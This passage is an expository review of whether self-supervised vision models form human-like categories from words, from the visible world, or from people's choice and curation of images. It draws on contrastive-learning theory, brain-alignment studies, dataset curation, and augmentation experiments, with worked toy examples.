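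Evidence from monkeys makes a purely verbal explanation harder to defend. Mehta and Bonner compared their networks with functional MRI responses from eight people and with electrical recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques. In both species, networks trained on as few as eight broad classes matched the high-level visual areas at least as well as networks trained on 1,000 names. Macaques do not learn category names, so words cannot explain the broad organisation of their visual cortex.

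## The view that human-like categories come from the visible world

Macaques share no words with people, but they see many of the same things. On a second view, seeing the same things is enough to form human-like categories, because people's names only label clusters of visible features that already exist.

Fur, a tail and four legs tend to occur together, and so do wheels, headlights and metal panels. These six features therefore don't turn up in all 64 possible combinations, and a learner that has noticed fur can expect a tail and rule out headlights. Whether a picture has an even number of brown pixels predicts nothing else about it. A learner that has to summarise pictures in a short list of numbers therefore gains a lot by recording fur and nothing by recording whether the brown pixel count is even. This would supply the weights missing from Watanabe's argument, because a group would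 count for more if membership predicted more.

However, fur and headlights are features people already pick out. If the starting list of features were strange enough, strange groups would be correlated too. A network starts from pixels, so the view needs an account of how the network gets from pixels to features like fur.

### How telling pictures apart can produce categories

In *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) observed that a network trained with labels, when given a picture of a leopard, also gives "jaguar" a fairly high score and "bookcase" a very low one, although the labels don't make "jaguar" a better wrong answer than "bookcase". They concluded that the similarity between leopards and jaguars came from the pictures. They then asked whether a network would still learn it if every picture had its own label.

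Wu and colleagues treated each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures as its own category. Their network turned each picture into 128 numbers, scaled so that every picture was a point on a sphere, and was trained to match each picture to its stored point. Like SimCLR's objective, this one pushes all pictures apart, even two pictures of leopards. But when they used the trained network's representations to guess ImageNet's 1,000 labels, they got 46.5% right, compared with 0.1% by chance.

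The leopards stay close partly because the network is trained on cropped and recoloured versions of each picture, so it has to use features that survive these changes, such as spots, which other leopards share. The network also applies the same internal settings to every picture, so a change that moves one leopard's point tends to move them all. It has only 128 numbers to describe each picture, and a feature that separates thousands of spotted animals from thousands of pieces of furniture lowers the loss on all those pictures, while one that separates two particular leopards helps with very few. The network therefore learns broad distinctions better than narrow ones, which leaves the leopards distinguishable but near one another.

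### A graph of six pictures

*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem. It uses a graph whose points are all possible altered pictures. The strength of the link between two pictures is the probability that altering one photograph twice at random produces both. For a crop of a cat and a crop of a dog, that probability is almost zero. Pictures of two very different French bulldogs may also have no direct link, but they are connected through a chain of intermediate bulldogs, each similar enough to the next that some altered picture could have come from either.

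This toy graph has six altered pictures, two each of dogs, wolves and chairs, all equally common. The left-hand column gives one altered copy of a photograph, and the invented numbers in its row are the chances that a second copy of the same photograph is each of the other pictures.

| First copy | The same picture | The other one of its kind | Each picture of the related kind | Each unrelated picture |
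|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or wolf | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Chair | 0.53 | 0.43 | none | 0.01 |

We can give every picture a number, then replace each number with the average over the possible second copies, weighted by these chances. For some patterns of numbers, this multiplies every number by the same factor. For example, one pattern gives 1 to each dog and wolf and −2 to each chair. A dog's new number is then 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−2) = 0.94, and a chair's is −1.88, so the factor is 0.94. Such patterns are called eigenvectors, and the factors are called eigenvalues.

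| Pattern | Factor |
|---|---|
| 1 for every picture | 1 |
| 1 for dogs and wolves, −2 for chairs | 0.94 |
| 1 for dogs, −1 for wolves, 0 for chairs | 0.62 |
| 1 for one dog, −1 for the other, 0 for the rest | 0.10 |
| 1 for one dog, one wolf and one chair, −1 for the rest | 0.10 |

Averaging preserves patterns that follow the strong links and nearly erases those that cut across them. The last row shows the sort of gerrymandered group that is equal to any other under Watanabe's theorem. Here its factor is only 0.10, compared with 0.94 for the division between animals and chairs.

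Training finds the patterns with the largest factors. Write the chances as a six-by-six matrix A, and let F hold k numbers for each picture, one picture per row. A classical theorem shows that the F that minimises

$$\lVert A - FF^{\top}\rVert^2$$

consists of the k patterns with the largest factors, apart from scaling and rotation. HaoChen and colleagues multiplied out the square for the general case and found that, up to a constant, it equals a loss that a network can minimise without anyone building the graph:

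$$L(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^{\top}f(x^{+})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^{\top}f(x^{-}))^2\big]$$

Here x and x⁺ are altered copies of one photograph, x⁻ is an altered copy of an independently drawn photograph, and 𝔼 is the average over all such pairs. The first term rewards similarity between copies of the same photograph, and the second penalises overlap between copies of independent ones. SimCLR's loss combines the same two parts differently, and HaoChen and colleagues found that the two losses perform about equally well. Contrastive training is therefore close to spectral clustering, an older method of dividing a graph using its eigenvectors.

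In the toy graph, the length of the list determines how fine the categories are:

| Numbers per picture | Cosine, two dogs | Cosine, dog and wolf | Cosine, dog and chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

With two numbers, the network separates only animals from chairs. With a third, it also separates dogs from wolves but keeps them closer to each other than to chairs. It needs more numbers to distinguish the two dogs. No label or caption contributed to this, though people chose the augmentations that determine the links.

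The theorem guarantees less than the toy graph suggests. It bounds the error of a simple classifier trained on the finished representations at roughly α/ρ², where α measures how often an altered picture no longer reveals its label and ρ measures how hard each cluster in the graph is to split. The bound is useful only if human categories are already well-separated clusters, so it can't show that they are. It would also hold for a category made up of all dogs and all chairs, as long as few links led out of it, so it doesn't imply that dogs end up near wolves. That depends on the weak links of 0.09, which might come from huskies that could pass for wolves. If all the links between kinds were zero, a representation with three numbers per picture would put dogs, wolves and chairs at right angles to one another, much as neural collapse does in a label-supervised network with many categories.

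### From labels to pictures in the study of the brain

For several years, the brain evidence favoured labels as the source of human-like categories. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 models with how the inferotemporal cortex of people and monkeys responded to about 90 pictures. In both species, human and animal faces formed a single cluster, and animate things were clearly separate from inanimate ones. None of the models trained without labels reproduced this grouping. A deep network trained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet pictures came closest, but it matched the human data fully only after the researchers re-weighted its layers and added combinations of its features chosen to separate animate things, faces and bodies from everything else.

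Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte suggested that features learned from category labels are needed to explain this region. But the label-supervised network was the only deep network in the comparison. The others were mostly hand-designed filters and small models, and the two other models trained with labels were trained on only 884 pictures. The deep network's better match to the region could have come from its depth or from the number of pictures it was trained on.

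Contrastive learning made a fairer comparison possible because the same network design could now be trained with or without labels. Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues reported in 2021 that contrastive networks predicted responses in three visual areas (V1, V4 and inferotemporal cortex) as well as label-supervised ones did. They also trained networks on video from cameras worn by infants. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) describes that work and reports a similar result for the human brain.

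The researchers trained the network AlexNet on ImageNet's pictures with and without the labels. The version without labels received five altered copies of each picture. It learned to move their representations towards the average of the five and away from those of the 4,096 most recent pictures. The researchers then compared both versions with functional MRI responses to two sets of pictures, one of eight items in five orientations and one of 72 everyday objects. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the version without labels fitted the responses better than the version with labels, or not significantly worse.

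Training with labels did help networks distinguish ImageNet's own categories. When Konkle and Alvarez guessed each picture's label from those of its 200 nearest neighbours, they were right 58.8% of the time with the label-supervised network, 37.3% with the self-supervised one and 3.5% with an untrained one. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) also compared the two kinds of training, using only whether each number in a representation was positive or negative. They detected nine of 12 broad ImageNet categories in the self-supervised DINOv2 and 11 in a label-supervised network of the same design. The label-supervised network had the advantage of training on ImageNet's own labels.

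So the self-supervised network had less distinct categories but fitted the brain equally well. This may be partly because the brain comparison re-weighted each network's features for every voxel, which can hide differences in how strongly the two networks weighted them. Neither network did well on the everyday objects. In the front part of the object-processing region, the self-supervised network accounted for about 32% of the explainable variance and the label-supervised one for about 28%. Training on ImageNet's labels therefore didn't improve the fit for man-made objects, where names would intuitively matter most.

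### Units for faces, bodies, scenes and words

The human visual cortex contains regions that respond much more to faces, bodies, scenes or written words than to other things. One explanation is that each region is a specialised module for something important to people. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, tested whether such selectivity could arise without anything designed specifically for those categories. They again used an AlexNet, and trained it on ImageNet without labels using a method called Barlow Twins. This method trains a network to give two altered copies of a picture the same list of numbers, while making the entries in the list as independent of one another as possible.

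They then searched it for selective units, using the same pictures that neuroscientists use to find the corresponding regions in people. In one late layer, 35.7% of the units were selective for one of the four categories, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network. The selectivity in the untrained network was also weaker and, unlike that in the trained network, disappeared with a new set of pictures.

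Prince and colleagues next switched off all the units selective for one category and measured how well a simple classifier could still recognise each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Switching off the face units harmed different categories from switching off the scene units. Across the 1,000 categories, the two patterns of damage correlated at −0.21, while the average correlation between such patterns was 0.02. They could also use the selective units to predict responses in the matching regions of the human brain.

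Lu and Wang found that captions increase the number of selective units, but captions may be strengthening a kind of selectivity that pictures alone already produce. A network can develop even units for written words without any knowledge of language, since lines of letters look unlike anything else in a photograph. The features a network learns do depend on its training pictures. Prince and colleagues point out that a contrastive network trained only on faces would learn features for telling faces apart.

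### Object grouping and video

More recent self-supervised models do better than label-supervised ones on a simpler question, whether two spots in a picture belong to the same object. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) asked 72 students whether two dots on a photograph were on the same object. There were 1,020 trials, with four placements of the dots for each of 255 photographs. The students were right about 90% of the time. They took longer when the dots lay on parts with different textures or close to an object's edge.

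For each model, the researchers trained a small classifier to answer the same question from the representations of the two spots, using about 30,000 other examples based on outlines that people had drawn. The classifier was right on 91.9% of the students' trials with DINOv3, compared with 70.6% to 72.2% with label-supervised networks of the same architecture. DINOv3 also best predicted which trials would take people longest. Adeli and colleagues then trained label-supervised networks further to make the similarities among all the patches of a picture match those in a self-supervised network, which improved their predictions of human reaction times.

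DINOv3 learned from far more pictures than ImageNet contains, but dataset size can't be the whole explanation. The masked autoencoder, which did not have a larger dataset, scored 80.7%, well above the 70.6% of the network trained on ImageNet's labels. Yet it did worst in Takahashi and colleagues' tests of human-like categories. A network can therefore be good at finding the boundary between a dog and a sofa without representing dogs as similar to wolves. These results support the idea that objects can be discovered from pictures, which is a weaker claim than that kinds of object can be.

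A study using video also appears to support the view. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 models with functional MRI recordings from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second clips. V-JEPA 2, a family of self-supervised models that learn by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a video, scored best overall. These models came first whether the researchers correlated similarity matrices or fitted linear maps to the brain responses.

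But V-JEPA 2's lead was small. The image-text model CLIP and a network trained to recover the three-dimensional shape of a scene were close behind, and in most brain regions several models were statistically about as good as the best one. With fitted maps, the best models predicted a person's responses at least as well as other people's brains did, which makes the models hard to rank. Höfling and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. Each brain region is more similar to some regions than to others, in a pattern that is stable from person to person, and a model of that region should reproduce the pattern. Even the top-ranked models often failed this test. V-JEPA 2's first place shows that a model can do very well on these measures without words, but it doesn't show that learning without words works better.

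### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If the structure of the world determines what a good learner finds, different learners should end up alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they do, and propose that networks trained on pictures or on sentences are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this case, the shadows are the pictures and sentences.

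To measure how closely two models agreed, they listed each item's nearest neighbours in each model and took the share that appeared in both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a varied set of tasks were more alike than those that did badly. They also compared vision models that processed pictures from Wikipedia with language models that processed the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it agreed with the vision models.

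Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a single task. A larger network is more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which rules out many of the remaining possibilities.

They also prove convergence for an idealised world made up of separate events, where every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Suppose that a contrastive network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. At its optimum, the similarity of observations a and b is, up to a constant,

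$$f(a)^{\top}f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

The fraction compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Each picture and each description stands for one event, so the probabilities are the same for pictures and descriptions. A network trained on pictures therefore gets the same similarities as one trained on descriptions.

The spectral account uses nearly the same quantity. In the graph of six pictures, two pictures occur together when they come from the same photograph. The two dogs do so 2.1 times as often as independent pictures would, a dog and a wolf 0.54 times as often, and a dog and a chair 0.06 times as often. HaoChen and colleagues' loss trains a model to approximate these ratios, while the loss in the idealised world trains it to approximate their logarithms, which are 0.74, −0.62 and −2.81.

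If occurring together means being close in time, though, the resulting similarities may not match human categories well. Dogs appear with leads far more often than with wolves, so a dog would be more similar to a lead than to a wolf. Two networks could learn exactly the same similarities and still not group things into kinds the way people do.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and captions don't correspond one to one. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and most captions leave out most of the picture. When they used more detailed captions, agreement between the vision and language models rose. They also acknowledge that the highest agreement was only 0.16 out of 1. That is well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance with 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours each, but it means that on average fewer than two of a picture's ten neighbours are also neighbours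 of its caption.

### What converges after correction

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the reported convergence between models comes from their size. Certain similarity scores rise when representations have more entries, even if the two models have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck.

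To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled the pairing between pictures and captions many times and repeated the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. They then rescaled the scores, setting zero at the score that only about 5% of the shuffled versions exceeded. If that threshold is 0.25, for example, a raw score of 0.30 becomes (0.30 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.07.

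Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, a global measure based on the similarities between all pairs of items correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for agreement about nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which things are near each other, and present this as a refinement of the hypothesis, not a refutation.

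You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, reply that this comparison mixed up two differences between the measures. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the others are global and use them. They built a global measure that also ignores exact distances, based on the shortest set of links that connects all the items. More capable models agreed more on which pairs of items these links join, even after the correction. When the links also had to match in length, agreement fell and the trend flattened, and the same happened with nearest neighbours. So models seem to converge more on which things are related than on how closely they are related. This leaves part of Watanabe's problem unsolved, since people's judgments depend on how much weight each relation gets.

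The newest evidence for convergence comes from Murphy and Brostow's *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026). For a given word or category, they found the direction of change inside a network that most increases the network's tendency to produce it. They then fitted a single rotation that carries these directions from a language model trained only on text into image classifiers that had never processed text. The rotation also worked for categories left out of the fitting. When they added the rotated direction for one of these categories to a classifier, that category's score rose above almost all the others. The match is striking given how differently the models were trained, but the classifiers had learned from ImageNet's labels, so people had already chosen their categories. Their result would bear more directly on the visible-world view if it held for networks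 trained without labels.

### Why agreement among models is not enough

Models can agree because they were built and trained in similar ways. Gröger and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes convergence to similar training data, objectives and scale. Architecture may also contribute, since Konkle and Alvarez found that untrained networks matched early visual cortex about as well as trained ones. Huh and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers' choices could steer models towards human-like representations, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible, because researchers often want systems that perform as people do.

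Any number of networks trained on the graph of six pictures would find the same patterns, because the links determine them. If the augmentations had always preserved colour, the links would have followed colour more closely, and the networks might have agreed just as well on categories such as brown things and white things. Their agreement would show that they had learned from the same graph, but not whether that graph reflects the world or the way somebody set up the training. Agreement would be better evidence about the world if each model's pictures and objective had been chosen independently of the other models'.

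Landau and Keren (2026) raise a further difficulty in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, and occasionally when it sees a horse in bad light. Something must determine whether the state stands for "dog", which would make the response to the horse a mistake, or for "dog or badly lit horse", which would make it correct. Showing that two networks treat the same things as similar can't settle this, because both could have the same state and respond to the same horses. Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the rest of the system uses the state for.

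*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations in different models tend to align, but rejects the Platonic explanation as unclear. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint of this convergence in terms of the probabilities of events in the world. A probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations could not converge on it. They could still converge on an accurate model of those probabilities, which is how Huh and colleagues put their central claim, but an accurate model of how often things occur together doesn't determine where one category ends and the next begins. In the toy graph, dogs and wolves fall into one category when each picture is represented by two numbers and into separate categories when it is represented by three, even though the probabilities are the same.

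## The view that human-like categories come from people's choice of images

On a third view, much of the similarity between self-supervised models and people comes from how people select images. The toy graph of dogs, wolves and chairs forms neat clusters partly because it contains nothing else. Pictures of a chair leg behind a curtain, or of fur too close to the lens to identify, would have blurred the boundaries. Real collections also leave out most such pictures, because people choose what to photograph and which photographs to keep. Removing the labels still leaves the human judgment in the pictures and the training method.

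People who hold this view can accept that dogs share fur and tails. Their claim is about how much weight each feature gets, which Watanabe's argument leaves open. A network gives weight to whatever features help it in training, and people's choice of images affects which features help.

### Collecting the pictures

The makers of ImageNet picked nouns from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into sets of synonyms. They searched the web for pictures of each noun and had people check the results. So every picture is there because somebody accepted it as an example of a named category. DINO trained without the labels, but it still learned from about 1,300 pictures for each of 1,000 names. More than a hundred of the names are dog breeds, so a network that has to tell the pictures apart gets a lot of practice with dogs.

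DINOv3 learned from a much larger collection, in which the human influence is less obvious. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025, *DINOv3*) started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts. They used the older model DINOv2 to group similar pictures into 200 million small clusters, merged these in four steps into 25,000 large ones, and sampled evenly across them. This left about 1.7 billion pictures. They then added pictures from the same pool that resembled those in chosen research datasets, as well as some whole public collections, including ImageNet and a set of street views. One training step in ten used only the standard ImageNet pictures.

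This sorting required no labels, but it used DINOv2 to determine which pictures were similar, and DINOv2's own training set also came from a search for pictures resembling those in research datasets. Earlier human choices therefore influenced the new collection through DINOv2.

Siméoni and colleagues measured the effect by training networks in shorter runs on different versions of the data, then testing how well the networks could identify plant and animal species and ImageNet's categories.

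| Training pictures | ImageNet categories | Species |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted Instagram pool | 80.1% | 70.1% |
| Sampled evenly across clusters | 79.4% | 81.3% |
| Chosen for resemblance to research datasets | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| Full mixture | 84.6% | 87.0% |

Curation made a large difference for species but a small one for ImageNet's categories, even though the full mixture contained ImageNet itself. A network can apparently learn most of those categories from an unsorted pool, so curation can't be their main source. But people still chose to take and post the pictures in that pool. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) call such pictures "human-centric" in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, in contrast to the cell and satellite images on which they trained other versions of DINOv3.

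### Framing the photographs

People tend to photograph things they have names for and to put them near the middle of the frame. They rarely post pictures of things like the gap between two parked cars. This matters for methods such as DINO and SimCLR, which train a network to match different crops of the same photograph.

Suppose each crop takes the full height of a photograph and half its width, at a random position. If a dog fills the middle half of the width, every crop contains at least half of the dog, so the network can match any two crops by features of dogs. If the dog fills only the leftmost tenth, one crop in five contains any of it, and only one pair of crops in 25 has some of the dog in both. The network then has to match most pairs by something else, such as the lighting or the wallpaper.

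A photographer who centres a dog in the frame provides some of the information a label would, because the framing singles out the dog as the thing to recognise. The tests may also favour models trained on photographs of single objects, because each picture in THINGS stands for a single noun and so resembles those photographs.

### Telling the network what to ignore

Chen and colleagues had to choose SimCLR's augmentations with care, and von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out what such a choice commits a network to. They divide the facts behind a picture into content, which the augmentations never change, and style, which they may change. They then consider a network f that minimises

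$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert f(x)-f(\tilde{x})\rVert^2\big] - H(f(x))$$

Here x is a picture, x̃ is an altered copy, and 𝔼 is the average over such pairs. The entropy H is higher when the representations are spread more evenly over the available space. The first term rewards similar representations for x and x̃, and the second stops the network from giving every picture the same representation. SimCLR's loss approximates this one when each picture is compared with very many others. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and some further assumptions, the network keeps all the content and none of the style.

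In the theorem, content is whatever the chosen augmentations leave unchanged, which need not be the kind of object shown. Von Kügelgen and colleagues remark that designing augmentations "arguably constitutes a form of weak supervision".

They also tested this on computer-generated pictures of seven objects, including a teapot, a hare and a cow, whose positions, rotations and colours varied. They trained networks with different augmentations and measured how well they could recover each fact about the scene from the representations, with 1 as a perfect score.

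| Augmentation | Which object | Object's colour | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

With crops alone, the network kept the background colour and lost most of the information about the object, so it would tend to group a teapot with a cow if both stood against green. With both augmentations, it would group teapots with teapots. The pictures came from the same collection and only the researchers' instructions about what to ignore had changed, so in this case people did supply the weights given to different features.

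However, another part of the experiment supports the view that human-like categories come from the visible world. The researchers generated the same object again with a different colour, position or rotation, instead of altering finished pictures. The networks then identified the object perfectly, whichever of these had changed. Real objects also move and pass through different light, so a network might learn to ignore such changes from video of them. Somebody still had to ensure that both pictures in a pair showed the same object, but in ordinary video, objects usually stay the same from one moment to the next without anyone arranging it.

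### Expecting groups of equal size

In *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) showed mathematically that several self-supervised methods resemble K-means, an older way of dividing data into clusters that works best when the clusters are about equally large. The methods therefore implicitly favour features that divide the pictures into groups of similar size.

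The assumption is easiest to find in a method called MSN, in which a network assigns pictures to unnamed slots, much as DINO does. Its loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n^{+},p_n) - \lambda H(\bar{p})$$

$p_n$ and $p_n^{+}$ are the slot probabilities for two altered copies of picture n, and the first term is lowest when the model confidently assigns both copies to the same slot. $\bar{p}$ is the average use of each slot over all pictures. Its entropy $H(\bar{p})$ is highest when every slot gets an equal share, and λ sets the weight of this entropy term.

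Suppose a network has two slots for eight pictures, six of dogs and two of chairs, and that three of the dogs and one of the chairs are indoors. The network could sort the pictures by kind, which puts six in one slot and two in the other, or by setting, which puts four in each. If the augmentations leave both differences intact, the first term can be zero either way. The entropy is 0.56 for sorting by kind and 0.69 for sorting by setting, so with λ equal to 1 the losses are −0.56 and −0.69. The network therefore gets a lower loss by sorting by setting and ignoring the difference between dogs and chairs. If there had been four dogs and four chairs, the two losses would have been equal.

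ImageNet fits this assumption because its makers gathered similar numbers of pictures for each name. Outside such collections, a few kinds of thing are usually common and most are rare. To test how much the balance matters, Assran and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet without labels and changed only which pictures appeared together in a batch. Some batches drew on 960 categories and others on two, or eight for SimCLR, but every picture was equally likely to appear over the full training run. The narrow batches lowered later accuracy on ImageNet's labels by 11.2 percentage points for SimCLR and 17.7 for MSN. Pictures of what MSN had learned from the narrow batches showed more features such as pose and texture, and fewer specific to one kind of object.

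Batches this lopsided are an extreme case, but a second experiment used a milder imbalance. Assran and colleagues pasted a handwritten digit into the corner of grey photographs, with some digits more common than others. A network trained to sort the pictures into groups of equal size discarded information about the digits. When they set the target group sizes to match how common each digit was, the network placed pictures with the same digit close together.

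So a network may ignore a visible feature because of how often it occurs in the collection. People influence how often features occur when they balance the data, and the nouns they use determine what they balance. A collection with equal numbers of pictures for each ImageNet name has as many pictures of each dog breed as of teapots, and therefore far more dogs than teapots. DINOv3 spreads pictures evenly over its slots, using a procedure from an earlier method, SwAV, and much of its data is sampled evenly across clusters.

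The masked autoencoder's training method doesn't rely on this assumption, and narrow batches changed its accuracy by only 0.1 points. It also matched people worst of the self-supervised models that Takahashi and colleagues compared. The choice-of-images view would predict this, but the masked autoencoder differs from the other models in too many ways for the result to be strong evidence.

### Words inside the pictures

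A network trained without captions can still learn from writing, because photographs contain signs, packaging and book covers. The units for written words that Prince and colleagues found may respond only to how writing looks. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) found that the two largest DINOv3 models also represent some of what words mean.

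They printed each of 1,481 words and names, and 80 invented words, on the same 96 photographs, which contained no other writing. For each word, they took the network's representation of a photograph with the word on it and subtracted its representation of the same photograph with the letters scrambled into a textured patch. They averaged these differences over the 96 photographs and subtracted the average for the whole vocabulary, which left a list of numbers for each word. They could then compare the lists to find which words were closest to one another.

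The two large DINOv3 models each placed the capital among the ten words nearest to the country's name for 36 of 60 countries. CLIP-B, which learned from captions, did so for 33, and DINOv2-G, the largest DINOv2 model, for none. The difference of three countries is too small to show that DINOv3 is better than CLIP. When the researchers started from the capital and looked for the country, DINOv3's score fell and CLIP-B's rose. The three words nearest to "germany" were "berlin", "vienna" and "edelweiss" in the smaller of the two DINOv3 models, and "meatloaf", "gatorade" and "heineken" in DINOv2-G.

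Words with related meanings sometimes look alike, so Gjølbye and colleagues excluded pairs of words with a common root and checked that related words shared about as many letters as random pairs of the same length. They also sorted nouns and brand names into four groups by spelling and put equal numbers from each category of meaning into every group, so that a word's spelling group did not predict its category. Finally, they tested an untrained network, which can respond only to visual form. A third of the time, it found a word that differed by one letter, but it found only one capital in 60.

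Appearance still strongly influenced the trained models. "Torch" was usually closer to "touch" than to "flashlight", and in the largest DINOv3 the synonym was closer in only 17 of 150 such comparisons. A word's synonym was among its ten nearest words 10% of the time in that model, 20% in CLIP-B and around 70% in models that process text.

The written words also matched pictures of the things they name. For more than half of 200 names, the smaller DINOv3 model's list of numbers for the written word, such as "tiger", was closer to its average for pictures of that thing than to its average for any other ImageNet category. This remained true when the researchers left out pictures that contained writing. Writing could therefore have influenced how the model represents objects, but the experiment didn't test whether it had.

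Gjølbye and colleagues leave open where the word meanings came from. The meanings may have come from images where related words appear together, such as a poster with both "Germany" and "Berlin" on it, or from brand names that often appear on the same kind of product. Instagram posts contain many images of both kinds. Size alone does not explain the result, since DINOv2-G and another self-supervised model with at least a billion parameters showed nothing similar.

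This weakens the assumption that a model trained on images alone has had no exposure to language. It also complicates Mehta and Bonner's finding that classes taken from DINOv3 work much like those taken from CLIP, at least if they used one of the large versions of DINOv3. But it can't explain the categories of self-supervised models in general. Nalagatla and colleagues found that DINOv2 separates most of ImageNet's broad categories, and DINOv2 shows no sign of representing the meaning of written words.

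### Pictures that nobody composed

If photographers' choices were essential, a network trained on pictures nobody composed should fail to learn familiar categories. Video from cameras worn by small children comes close to being uncomposed. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) note in *Objects Before Words* that when a caregiver names something in these recordings, the object is often out of view or hard to make out among other things.

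*Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020) reported that self-supervised networks could learn useful visual categories from this kind of video. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023) followed up with 472 hours of recordings from three children aged six to 31 months. Orhan and Lake trained separate networks on each child's video and compared them with networks of the same design trained on other pictures. The scores below are averages over nine recognition and outlining tasks, relative to a network trained on all of ImageNet.

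| Training pictures | Relative score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100% |
| YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5% |
| One child's video, 194 hours | 69.7% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| Adults' head-camera video, 200 hours | 65.6% |
| None | 18.6% |

The comparison with YouTube is the most informative about framing, because people chose to film and upload those clips. They improved the score by only about five points over a similar amount of one child's video, even though their content was far more varied. Composed shots don't seem necessary for most of what these tasks measure.

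The network trained on one child's video also developed broad groups. When Orhan and Lake mapped its average representation of each ImageNet category, dogs tended to lie near other dogs, as did birds, vehicles, food and clothing near others of their kind. An untrained network showed little or no such grouping. The child-trained network sometimes wrongly matched a picture of an elephant with dogs or monkeys, which are also mammals. Orhan and Lake did not compare these groups with people's similarity judgments, so the result supports human-like categories only at the coarse level.

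The network was worse than one trained on ImageNet at separating objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, even though photographers had framed every picture, so a lack of framing may not explain it. Orhan and Lake suspect that a network has to learn from objects against many different backgrounds before it can ignore the background.

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) also used head-camera video, but they trained their model on the speech the child heard too. Their work is therefore better evidence about learning words from pictures that no one composed than about learning categories without words.

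Some human choices remain even when no photographer frames the images. Orhan and Lake used DINO, whose augmentations people had developed on ImageNet. People also influenced what appeared in the footage, because a child tends to turn towards interesting things and adults hold things up for the child to look at.

### Training without colour changes

In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) tested how much the augmentations contribute. They trained DINOv2 on 142 million pictures with progressively fewer augmentations and measured its accuracy on ImageNet's labels.

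| What differed between copies of a picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crop, size, colour, blur and mirror image | 84.4% |
| Crop and size, with the same colour changes and blur in every copy | 84.0% |
| Crop and size | 83.5% |
| Crop only | 83.4% |

The second row separates two effects of augmentations. Changing a picture's colours gives the network more varied training material, and changing them differently in each copy also trains it to ignore colour. When every copy got the same colours, the material was still varied, but the network was no longer trained to ignore colour. The score fell by only 0.4 points, or 1.3 when the network trained on ImageNet's smaller set. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentations help mainly by making a dataset effectively larger, and matter less when the dataset is already large.

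That is a serious objection to the idea that self-supervised models get their categories from instructions about colour. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' networks needed such an instruction to recognise a teapot, but they learned from artificial scenes with seven objects. A large collection of photographs seems varied enough for a network to learn much the same categories without such an instruction.

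The accuracy figures may understate the effect on human alignment because the classifier used to measure accuracy can re-weight the network's features. When the researchers compared the features directly, altered copies of the same picture had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 after training with all the augmentations and 0.56 after training with crops alone. The augmentations therefore changed which images the network represented as similar, although the classifier could largely compensate.

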